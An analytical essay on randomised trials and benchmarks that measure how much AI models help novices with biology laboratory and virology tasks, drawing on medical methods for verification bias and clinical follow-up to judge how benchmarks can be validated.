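*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes its trial as the largest and longest of AI assistance for novices in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

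Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave all participants safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. The control group could watch videos and read forums but not post questions, and a firewall blocked their access to AI tools.

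The five tasks stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The fifth task was measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

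Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people assessing their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before assessment. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They were still blinded at that point, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

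The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. The success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
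| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by up to about 10 percentage points or raising it by up to about 7.

No difference on an individual task was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (p = 0.025). That p-value overstates the evidence because people chose whether to keep attending, so the groups being compared were no longer fully randomised. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests.

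Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding.

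They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is less impressive than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reached a late step had usually completed the earlier ones. If chance had put a few extra capable people in the AI group, that group would have done better on nearly every step even without any help from AI.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

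The power of a trial is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the effect really has a given size. For two groups of about 76, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is approximately:

p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/76 + p₁(1 − p₁)/77]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates without and with AI, 1.645 sets the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the 80% power. If p₀ is 6.6%, as in the control group, the two sides are equal when p₁ is about 20%, because the square root is then 0.054, which gives a difference of 13.4 percentage points. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

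Hong and colleagues calculated power from the control group's actual success rate. They found a power of 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (a true success rate with AI of about 12%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). The approximation above gives 34% and 67%. By either calculation, the trial would have missed a near doubling of the success rate about two times out of three.

The researchers expected the core tasks to be much easier than they were. They predicted that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them, and 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Forecasters outside the team also underestimated the difficulty.

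Once a trial has results, its confidence interval is more informative than its power, which doesn't take those results into account. Here the interval rules out more than the power calculation might suggest. If the true success rate with AI had been 20%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes in only about 2 of every 10,000 trials. So the trial is good evidence against a large average uplift from these models, but very weak evidence against a modest one.

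*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that uplift studies should have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It gives the example of a fivefold uplift, which the Active Site trial had over 99% power to detect. If the smallest effect of concern were a doubling, a trial would need about 440 people per group to meet the 95% standard, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

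The same paper recommends replacing the phrase "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, in which researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's result would support a claim of safety if that limit were 5, but not if it were 2, because the interval extends to 2.62. Nobody has shown what the limit should be, and it partly depends on how many people might try. If 1,000 novices attempted the core tasks and AI multiplied their 6.6% success rate by 1.42, about 28 more would succeed.

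### Larger effects at a computer

Trials that require no laboratory work have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to have AI or not. The alternating design compares each person with themselves, but it is not randomised because the order was fixed.

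Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, about a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the number of right answers per wrong answer with AI divided by the same number without it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while virologists scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But AI models working alone often did better than novices with AI, for example scoring 49% to the novices' 25% on a molecular biology test.

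The one exception to the uplift was a long virology design task, on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave participants the scientific paper the task was based on, so nobody had to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result shows little either way.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a planning trial in which participants with doctorates in biology each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

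| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the group's average had been below 1.8. It was far higher, and nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The groups were also very small. The Opus 4.6 group did worse on average than the group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but that may be due to chance or to the extra day the Opus 4.5 group had to spread out its 16 hours.

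In a second exercise in the same card, ten biologists with access to the model planned a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged none of the plans both strongly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Because there was no control group, the exercise can show how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

For later models, the published conclusions rely heavily on expert opinion. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but places it below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons and says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold too. It objects that the decision depends on the subjective assessments of perhaps fewer than ten experts,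 and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

### Why the laboratory results were so different

Both novice trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap between their results is not due to better AI models. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Part of the gap could be chance. The low end of the interval in Zhang and colleagues is an accuracy of about 12% with AI, or 2.4 times the control group's. The interval for a typical laboratory task extends to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly. But for the true effects to be equal, chance must have raised the estimate in Zhang and colleagues and lowered the one in the laboratory trial, and there are good reasons to expect a real difference.

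The most obvious reason is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical work. But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet AI seemed to help most with this task. The control group also did better at it than the researchers had expected.

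AI seemed to help least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in analysing sequences and choosing the right pieces on a computer. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

DNA assembly seems to have been the bottleneck. The published percentages imply that 14 people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA correctly. Without AI, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA. These numbers are too small to show that AI made DNA assembly harder, but they show how poor results on one task can cancel out gains on another when the outcome requires both.

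The bottleneck may have eased since 2025. In a separate test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed three quarters of 57 human specialists. Designing a sequence is different from assembling one, so this doesn't show how a newer model would have changed the trial. But if the main obstacle in 2025 was the models' mistakes rather than participants' lack of manual skill, the trial's findings could quickly become outdated.

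Participants may also have used the models badly. In the computer-based study, AI models alone often beat novices with AI, so some people must have ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment seems an obvious thing to ask about. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison is weak evidence, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. A better test would add a third group in which a skilled AI user sits beside each novice and writes the prompts.

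Finally, benchmarks leave out a large part of the task, which is working out what to ask. An expert has already written each question in precise technical language, with all the necessary information, so a novice can paste it into the model. In the laboratory, a novice who sees cloudy liquid in a dish has to work out whether anything is wrong, what might be relevant and how to describe it. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about novices who lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. This explanation is persuasive because it accounts for the results of both trials. The same models can be very good at answering benchmark questions and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. It also implies that people with some training might gain more than novices, which neither trial tested.

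### Problems that practitioners report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. Two of the interviewers also worked on the Active Site trial. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so the views are mostly those of outside researchers.

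The interviewees' difficulties fall under nine headings, which Paskov and colleagues sort by the type of validity they threaten. Construct validity is whether a study's task, control condition and AI system match what the researchers want to know about. Internal validity is whether AI access caused the difference between the groups. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, places and times. The examples in the table below come from the trials already described.

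| Problem | Validity at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | Construct | Active Site's participants did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire materials |
| The right control condition is unclear | Construct | Active Site blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show by default |
| Researchers cannot recruit the people of interest | External | Students stood in for determined attackers |
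| Skill with AI varies and grows | Internal and external | Four hours of training may not match months of practice |
| The AI system changes during the study | Construct and internal | GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the Active Site trial ended |
| Control participants use AI or learn from those who do | Internal | Four of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted to occasional use |
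| Participants know which group they are in | Internal and external | People without AI may lose heart, and people with it may expect too much |
| Secrecy limits what researchers publish | External | Anthropic gives the sizes of its groups but not how it assigned people to them |
| Results age quickly | External | Active Site's models were more than six months old when the paper appeared |

Active Site handled several of these problems well. It kept the groups in separate rooms and monitored their computers. It also repeated its analysis without the four people who had used AI, and the conclusions did not change. The remaining problems are mostly about how to interpret the result, and more careful administration would not solve them.

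Uplift trials provide better evidence of danger than of safety. One interviewee stressed that a study is feasible only if it restricts the possible routes to harm. Finding no uplift on the tested route therefore doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A positive result is easier to interpret, since one dangerous route is enough to show a risk.

Choosing a control group gets harder as AI spreads. A control group with no AI is increasingly artificial, but comparison with a group that has last year's model measures only the improvement since then. Another interviewee compared the danger to boiling a frog slowly. Suppose each new generation of models raises novices' success rate by a factor of 1.2. A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss each step, yet after five generations the rate would be about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift relative to the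 tools available in 2023, although participants recruited in 2026 have learned a good deal from AI since then and keep that knowledge even when restricted to the older tools.

The interviewees also distinguish between how much a model helps people today and how much it will help once they have had a few years to learn to use it. A trial measures only the current help, but developers deciding whether to release a model usually need the later figure, especially if they can't withdraw the model. Training participants for longer beforehand would bring the two figures closer, but some of the techniques people will use in two years don't exist yet.

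### Harmless tasks as surrogate outcomes

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure in place of an outcome they can't measure or can't wait for. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, and tumour size for survival. Performance on every harmless task in an uplift trial is also a surrogate, because the trial is meant to help establish whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely.

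A surrogate can mislead even if it predicts the real outcome well. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs reduced irregular beats, which were the surrogate, but killed patients through other effects.

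The statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition in 1989 that would prevent such a mistake. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the second requirement is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once researchers know a person's result on the surrogate, learning which treatment the person received should not change their prediction of the true outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because, among patients with equally steady heartbeats, those on the drugs were more likely to die.

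For an uplift trial, S is success in the laboratory tasks and Z is access to AI. The condition would hold if a novice who had completed the tasks with AI were exactly as likely to go on to cause a catastrophe as one who had completed them without it. There are good reasons to doubt this. AI might also help with obtaining materials, choosing a target or avoiding detection, none of which the Active Site trial measured. Suppose that 5% of novices complete the tasks whether or not they have AI, and that 1 in 1,000 of those would later succeed in an attack without AI, but 3 in 1,000 with it. The trial would find no uplift, although AI had tripled the risk. (These figures are invented.)

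A trial could also overstate how much AI adds to the risk. People who can complete the tasks only with AI's help are probably less skilled than those who can manage alone, and may be more likely to fail at later steps. If so, doubling the number of people who pass would less than double the risk. Active Site also says the virus in its trial is easier to produce than influenza, so success with it may be weak evidence that someone could produce a harder one.

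Medical researchers check a surrogate by collecting trials that measured both it and the true outcome, then seeing whether treatments that improved one also improved the other. Nobody can do this for AI-enabled catastrophes, because none has been observed. The forecasts estimate the link between surrogate and outcome by predicting how much the probability of an outbreak would rise if novices did better in a future trial, but they rest on judgement alone.

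*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a partial substitute. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar any two are, and test whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones. The paper suggests that, at a minimum, a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks it had not been fitted to, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. This would help researchers discard bad proxies. If success in growing one type of cell didn't predict success in growing another, they shouldn't use it to predict anything more ambitious. But researchers can never check the predictions on the dangerous task itself, so they would still have to assume that it resembles the harmless ones.

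## Checking cheap tests against a few expensive trials

An uplift trial takes months and costs too much to repeat for every new AI model, whereas a developer can run a benchmark on all of them. Doctors face a similar problem with prostate cancer. A blood test is cheap enough for mass screening, but a biopsy is painful and can cause bleeding or infection, so only some men have one. Researchers call it partial verification when only some of the people who took the index test (here, the blood test) also receive the reference standard (the biopsy).

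Whether a patient receives the reference standard often depends on their index test result, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, is the best way to find a clot in the lungs, but it can cause serious complications, so doctors consider it unethical for patients at low risk. In cancer of the oesophagus, doctors can take a biopsy from a spot that lights up on a scan, but if nothing lights up, they don't know where to put the needle. In both cases, people with a positive index test are much more likely to receive the reference standard.

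### The Begg–Greenes correction

Suppose 1,000 people take a cheap test and 200 test positive. Doctors verify 160 of the positives and find the disease in 120. They verify only 80 of the 800 negatives and find it in eight.

A researcher who analyses only the 240 verified people gets a sensitivity of 120/128, or 0.94, and a specificity of 72/112, or 0.64. Both figures are wrong because the verified group includes most of the people who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative. Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same test result, the unverified have the disease as often as the verified.

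| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 200 | 800 |
| Verified | 160 | 80 |
| Diseased among the verified | 120 (75%) | 8 (10%) |
| Estimated diseased among all tested | 150 | 80 |
| Estimated healthy among all tested | 50 | 720 |

The corrected sensitivity is 150/230, or 0.65, so the test misses about a third of cases, although it had seemed to catch nearly all of them. The corrected specificity is 720/770, or 0.94.

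The correction is valid only if the decision to verify depends solely on the test result. Suppose the doctors chose those 80 negatives because they had worrying symptoms, and only 2.5% of the other 720 are ill. Then 26 of the negatives are ill instead of 80, and the true sensitivity is 0.85. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect this problem from the data, because nobody recorded the relevant facts. If doctors did record the symptoms, researchers can use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times with plausible values based on everything known about the patient.

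The measured accuracy of PSA, the prostate blood test, may depend heavily on who has a biopsy. *Beyond PSA* (Al Barajraji, Coscarella et al., 2025) reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 20% at the usual cut-off among men whom doctors had referred. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial recommended a biopsy to every man still without a cancer diagnosis after seven years, whatever his PSA level. In that trial, the test had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% at almost the same cut-off. Selective verification can't explain the whole gap, because the trial enrolled only healthy men with low PSA levels, while referred men were more likely to have symptoms. But in a study of 6,691 volunteers that corrected for missing biopsies, the test also missed most tumours, 82% in men under 60 and 65% in older men, according to PBS (2003).

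### One missed case can change the answer

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, 400 of whom have a normal scan. Forty of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. If the biopsies find five cancers, the scan's corrected sensitivity is 57%. If they find two, it is 77%, and if they find none, it is 100%. Each cancer found among the 40 represents ten among the 400, so finding a few more or fewer by chance changes the estimate greatly.

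A published study of 435 women reported that a DNA test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case among the verified women would have reduced it to 70%. They suspect that no statistical method can make up for having no missed cases in the verified group. They suggest verifying a random sample of people with negative tests, large enough to include some missed cases, but this would put healthy people through unpleasant procedures.

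### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in a February 2026 essay for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. He suggests running an in-depth trial about every six months and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

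Righetti doesn't think cost is the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the biology benchmarks described earlier. This comparison somewhat favors trials, because repeating a trial requires new participants and weeks of laboratory time, unlike rerunning a benchmark. Righetti responds that models surpass the experts on most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark soon stops being useful for ruling out risk. He considers skilled staff harder to find than money, because the trial occupied four people for more than a year. He also wants Active Site to expand, so he is not a neutral judge of the value of trials.

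Righetti's proposal applies only if developers can meaningfully reverse their release decisions. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a bad trial result, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), other people can keep running their copies. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off.

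Even for a reversible release, developers could wait about eight months for a trial result. If a model is released just after one trial starts, the next might not start for six months and would then take about two months to run. Active Site's paper appeared almost six months after its last session, though researchers could tell developers the result sooner.

### How little a few matches prove

Suppose researchers run a separate trial for each of several models, and the benchmark's verdict matches the trial's every time. If the benchmark's true error rate is e, the probability of n matches in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

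e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten models the bound is 26%, because a benchmark wrong 26% of the time would still match all ten trials about once in 20 attempts. This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided interval given earlier for ten models. The table assumes that every trial costs as much as Active Site's and that researchers complete two a year.

| Models checked, all matching | Upper bound on the error rate | Cost | Time |
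|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | $3.8 million | 1 year |
| 10 | 26% | $19 million | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | $112 million | About 30 years |
| 299 | 1% | $568 million | About 150 years |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to prompt-based safety tests. The 299 harmless responses needed to bound the harm rate at 1% are easy to collect, and existing test suites are large enough to provide them. But validating a benchmark requires a whole model, with its own trial, for each observation.

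One mismatch among ten models raises the upper bound on the mismatch rate from 26% to 39%. With only that one mismatch, lowering the bound to 5% takes 93 models instead of 59. The calculation treats the models as independent draws, so the true bounds are looser if several come from one developer.

An overall error rate also combines missed dangers with false alarms. Researchers can measure how often a benchmark misses dangerous models only if some trials find real uplift, and how often it raises false alarms only if some trials reliably find none.

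Trials can also be wrong. If each had 80% power, a perfect benchmark checked on ten dangerous models would match all ten trials only about 11% of the time. Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones, and Kaur's approach can quantify this by comparing how probable a clean result is if the risk is acceptable and if it is elevated. The Active Site trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a negative result is 95% likely if there is no effect. It is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, so someone who initially thought the two equally probable should still give the doubling a 40% chance.

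This makes the first comparison between benchmarks and a laboratory trial hard to interpret. The trial found no significant uplift, which could mean that the benchmarks gave a false alarm or that the trial missed a modest effect.

### Which models the trial tested

Participants in the AI group of the Active Site trial could switch between models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the trial ended. The trial produced one result for all the models together, although the benchmarks had scored each model separately.

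Righetti argues that testing several models together is more efficient, and that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. Pooling does little harm if the result is negative, because novices who gained little when they could choose among all the leading models would probably have gained little from any one of them. But a positive result wouldn't show which model had helped. Comparing participants by the model they preferred wouldn't settle it, because they weren't randomly assigned to models. A pooled trial therefore counts as a single observation for validation. Testing three models separately, with groups of the same size and a shared control group, would take about 307 participants, twice as many as the trial had.

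Developers may also have replaced the tested models before the results arrive. The results can still be useful, because they show how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and evaluators can apply that relationship to newer models as long as it stays the same. If developers start training on similar questions, scores will rise without a matching gain in the laboratory. If a benchmark is useful for only a year, evaluators can check it against only two trials before retiring it, which leaves an upper bound of 78%.

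The way the models were selected is a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores on three benchmarks: the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of laboratory protocols and a set of DNA-cloning problems. That was sensible for a trial meant to find out whether AI was dangerous, and it satisfies the Begg–Greenes assumption because the choice depended on test results. But the correction also needs trial results for some models that the benchmarks cleared. A programme that runs trials only on top scorers has no such results, so it cannot estimate the share of cleared models that are dangerous.

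Three benchmarks influenced which models got a trial, so the researcher should account for all three. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to three tests in a screening study. Three pass-or-fail benchmarks have eight possible combinations of results, and every combination that occurs needs at least one model with a trial. Developers might also choose a model because a staff member had a bad feeling about it, or avoid a trial because they feared the result. No correction could account for those reasons unless somebody wrote them down.

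The medical remedy would be to run the expensive trial on a random sample of the models the benchmark cleared. This would not put patients through unnecessary biopsies, as it can in medicine, but somebody would have to spend nearly $2 million testing a model that everyone expected to be harmless. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, note that researchers can make a valid correction only if they know why results are missing, which they may if they planned partial verification in advance. They could give models just below the cut-off a higher chance of selection than very weak ones, as long as they fixed those chances beforehand and adjusted for them in the analysis.

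The samples would still be so small that one trial could greatly change the estimate. A benchmark might flag four of 20 models and clear the other 16. Suppose trials confirm that all four flagged models are dangerous, and researchers test two of the 16 at random. If both are harmless, the benchmark's estimated sensitivity is 100%. If one is dangerous, researchers would estimate that eight of the 16 are, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 4/12, or 33%.

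### Cheaper checks for some models

A developer might reserve laboratory trials for the most worrying models and check the rest more cheaply, for example with a study like the one by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices answered benchmark questions with and without AI. Such a study shows whether novices can get good answers from a model, but not whether they can use those answers in the laboratory.

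Using different standards for different cases is called differential verification, and it creates its own bias if researchers treat the results as interchangeable. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who could straighten their elbow could safely go without an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it were X-rayed, while most of those who could, which counted as a negative test, received only a phone call a week or so later. The study reported that a negative test was reliable enough to rule out a fracture. But 181 patients with a negative test had also been X-rayed, and a correction based on them put the test's reliability below the 97% the study's researchers wanted.

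Results for mid-2025 models suggest that the two kinds of AI study would probably disagree more than X-rays and phone calls do. If a developer judged some models by one kind of study and the rest by the other, "dangerous" could mean different things for different models. The developer should therefore report a benchmark's accuracy against each kind of study separately.

### Scores instead of verdicts

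If researchers compare benchmark scores with the size of the uplift, instead of reducing each trial to pass or fail, they can also learn from differences between models on the same side of the cut-off. If the correlation across ten models is 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, which is good evidence that higher scores go with more uplift. With the same correlation across only five models, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, which is too wide to be much use.

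Those figures assume that each trial measures uplift exactly. Active Site's main result had a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If true uplift also varied by about 4 points between models, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as roughly 0.65, and the interval for ten trials would run from 0.03 to 0.91. Grading could reduce the number of trials needed, but only if each trial were considerably more precise.

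Measuring partial progress can make estimates more precise without adding participants. Hong and colleagues modelled how far people advanced through the steps of each task and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped. But early progress is a less direct measure of the outcome of concern. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

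Using a graded benchmark score instead of pass or fail doesn't remove the need to run the trial on low-scoring models either. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a graded test, measuring accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. When only 10% of people, mostly high scorers, had their diagnosis verified, estimates corrected for the missing diagnoses typically ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, against a true value of 0.75. A study of 100 patients that verified every diagnosis would have been about as precise.

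A developer could instead use three categories, since "we cannot rule it out" is already a common verdict. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives "suspect" results from needle tests of breast lumps their own row in the Begg–Greenes table. This avoids forcing doubtful cases into the wrong row, but each row needs its own verified cases.

When trials are six months apart, the later models score higher on benchmarks and the later participants have had more practice with AI, so scores and uplift could rise together even if the benchmark measured nothing relevant. Including an older model in each new trial would help separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. If novices gained more from the same model than novices had a year earlier, a better model couldn't explain the increase. A developer would most often need to predict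 uplift from a new model that scored higher than any in the trials, and it would have to be careful about using the results to do that.

### What the trials would validate

Even a long series of successful checks would show only that a benchmark predicts uplift on a stand-in task, not that it predicts catastrophe. In the Active Site trial, participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. For the virus-production task, they used DNA that the researchers supplied, so someone who had failed to assemble DNA could still succeed. A benchmark could predict performance on these tasks very well and still give little idea of who could complete the whole process alone.

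A benchmark validated for novices would need separate validation for experts. Righetti says the trial directly addressed only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. He expects trials to be much harder for teams of experts designing new weapons, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and it isn't obvious how to define success at a task nobody has done. He recommends starting pilot studies now.

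## Waiting to see what happens after release

Unlike the standards described so far, clinical follow-up involves observing the harm that people fear. Doctors wait and use what later happens to a patient to decide whether the condition was present at the time of the test. Researchers rely on this method for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

A doctor who suspects such a clot usually asks about symptoms and medical history, then orders a blood test for D-dimer, a substance that forms when clots break down. A scan can show the clot itself, but it exposes the patient to radiation and an injected dye, so doctors try not to scan people who probably don't need it. *D-Dimer Use and Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis in Emergency Units* describes a study at nine centres in five countries. Patients with a positive D-dimer test had a scan, and researchers followed those with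 a negative test for three months, counting the negative result as correct if no clot appeared.

In the classical design, researchers do both tests close together so that the patient's condition has no time to change. In follow-up, they deliberately wait, assuming that an untreated clot present on the first day will usually cause symptoms within weeks.

In a Dutch study, *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, doctors ruled out a clot in 603 patients. After three months, the researchers sent questionnaires to the patients' general practitioners and learned that three of the 603 had a clot after all, a failure rate of 0.50% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 1.57%). The method suits the Netherlands because hospitals there routinely write to patients' general practitioners, who therefore hear about most diagnoses.

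A failure rate depends heavily on how many of the patients tested were ill. Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, pooled data on 35,248 patients. One checklist had a failure rate of 1.12% among people who had come to an emergency department on their own initiative, and 6.01% among people whom another doctor had referred. Its sensitivity was slightly higher in the referred group, but its failure rate was worse because about 20% of those patients had a clot, compared with 7% of the others. For the same reason, an AI developer that tested mostly weak models would have a very low failure rate.

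### Choosing how long to wait

If follow-up is too short, some clots will not have caused symptoms yet. If it is too long, some patients will develop new clots after the test, and these count against it even though it was right. Geersing and colleagues accepted studies with at least one month of follow-up, and three months is common. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* used 45 days. Its researchers acknowledge that a clot found in that time might be new, but by convention they counted it as a missed case. They also could not afford to scan patients without symptoms, so anyone with an undiagnosed clot counted as a correct negative.

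Some patients cannot be reached for follow-up. In an Australian study, *Economic evaluation of a clinical protocol for diagnosing emergency patients*, researchers sent each patient up to three questionnaires and phoned up to five times before giving up, then checked the state's register of deaths. They decided in advance to attribute any death to a clot unless a post-mortem ruled it out. Rules like this make a test look worse than it is, which is sensible when failures are so few. If six of the 603 Dutch patients had been untraceable and all six had clots, the failure rate would have tripled to 1.5%.

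Follow-up also changes the target condition, from having a clot to having a clot that causes symptoms. Kraaijpoel, Carrier and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic accuracy of three ultrasonography strategies for deep vein thrombosis*, reviewed studies of ultrasound scans for leg clots. In one study from 1990, 16% of patients with a negative whole-leg scan had a clot when doctors X-rayed their veins. In seven studies that used follow-up instead, only 1.0% of patients with a negative scan had a clot diagnosed later. Better machines may explain part of the gap, and the 1990 study had only 75 patients. But Kraaijpoel and colleagues suspect most of the missed clots never cause symptoms.

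Small clots in the lungs may behave similarly. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* cites a study in which doctors left 266 patients with such clots untreated, and 3.1% had another clot within 90 days. Some of the original clots may have been flaws in the scan, but if most were real, follow-up alone would have missed nearly all of them.

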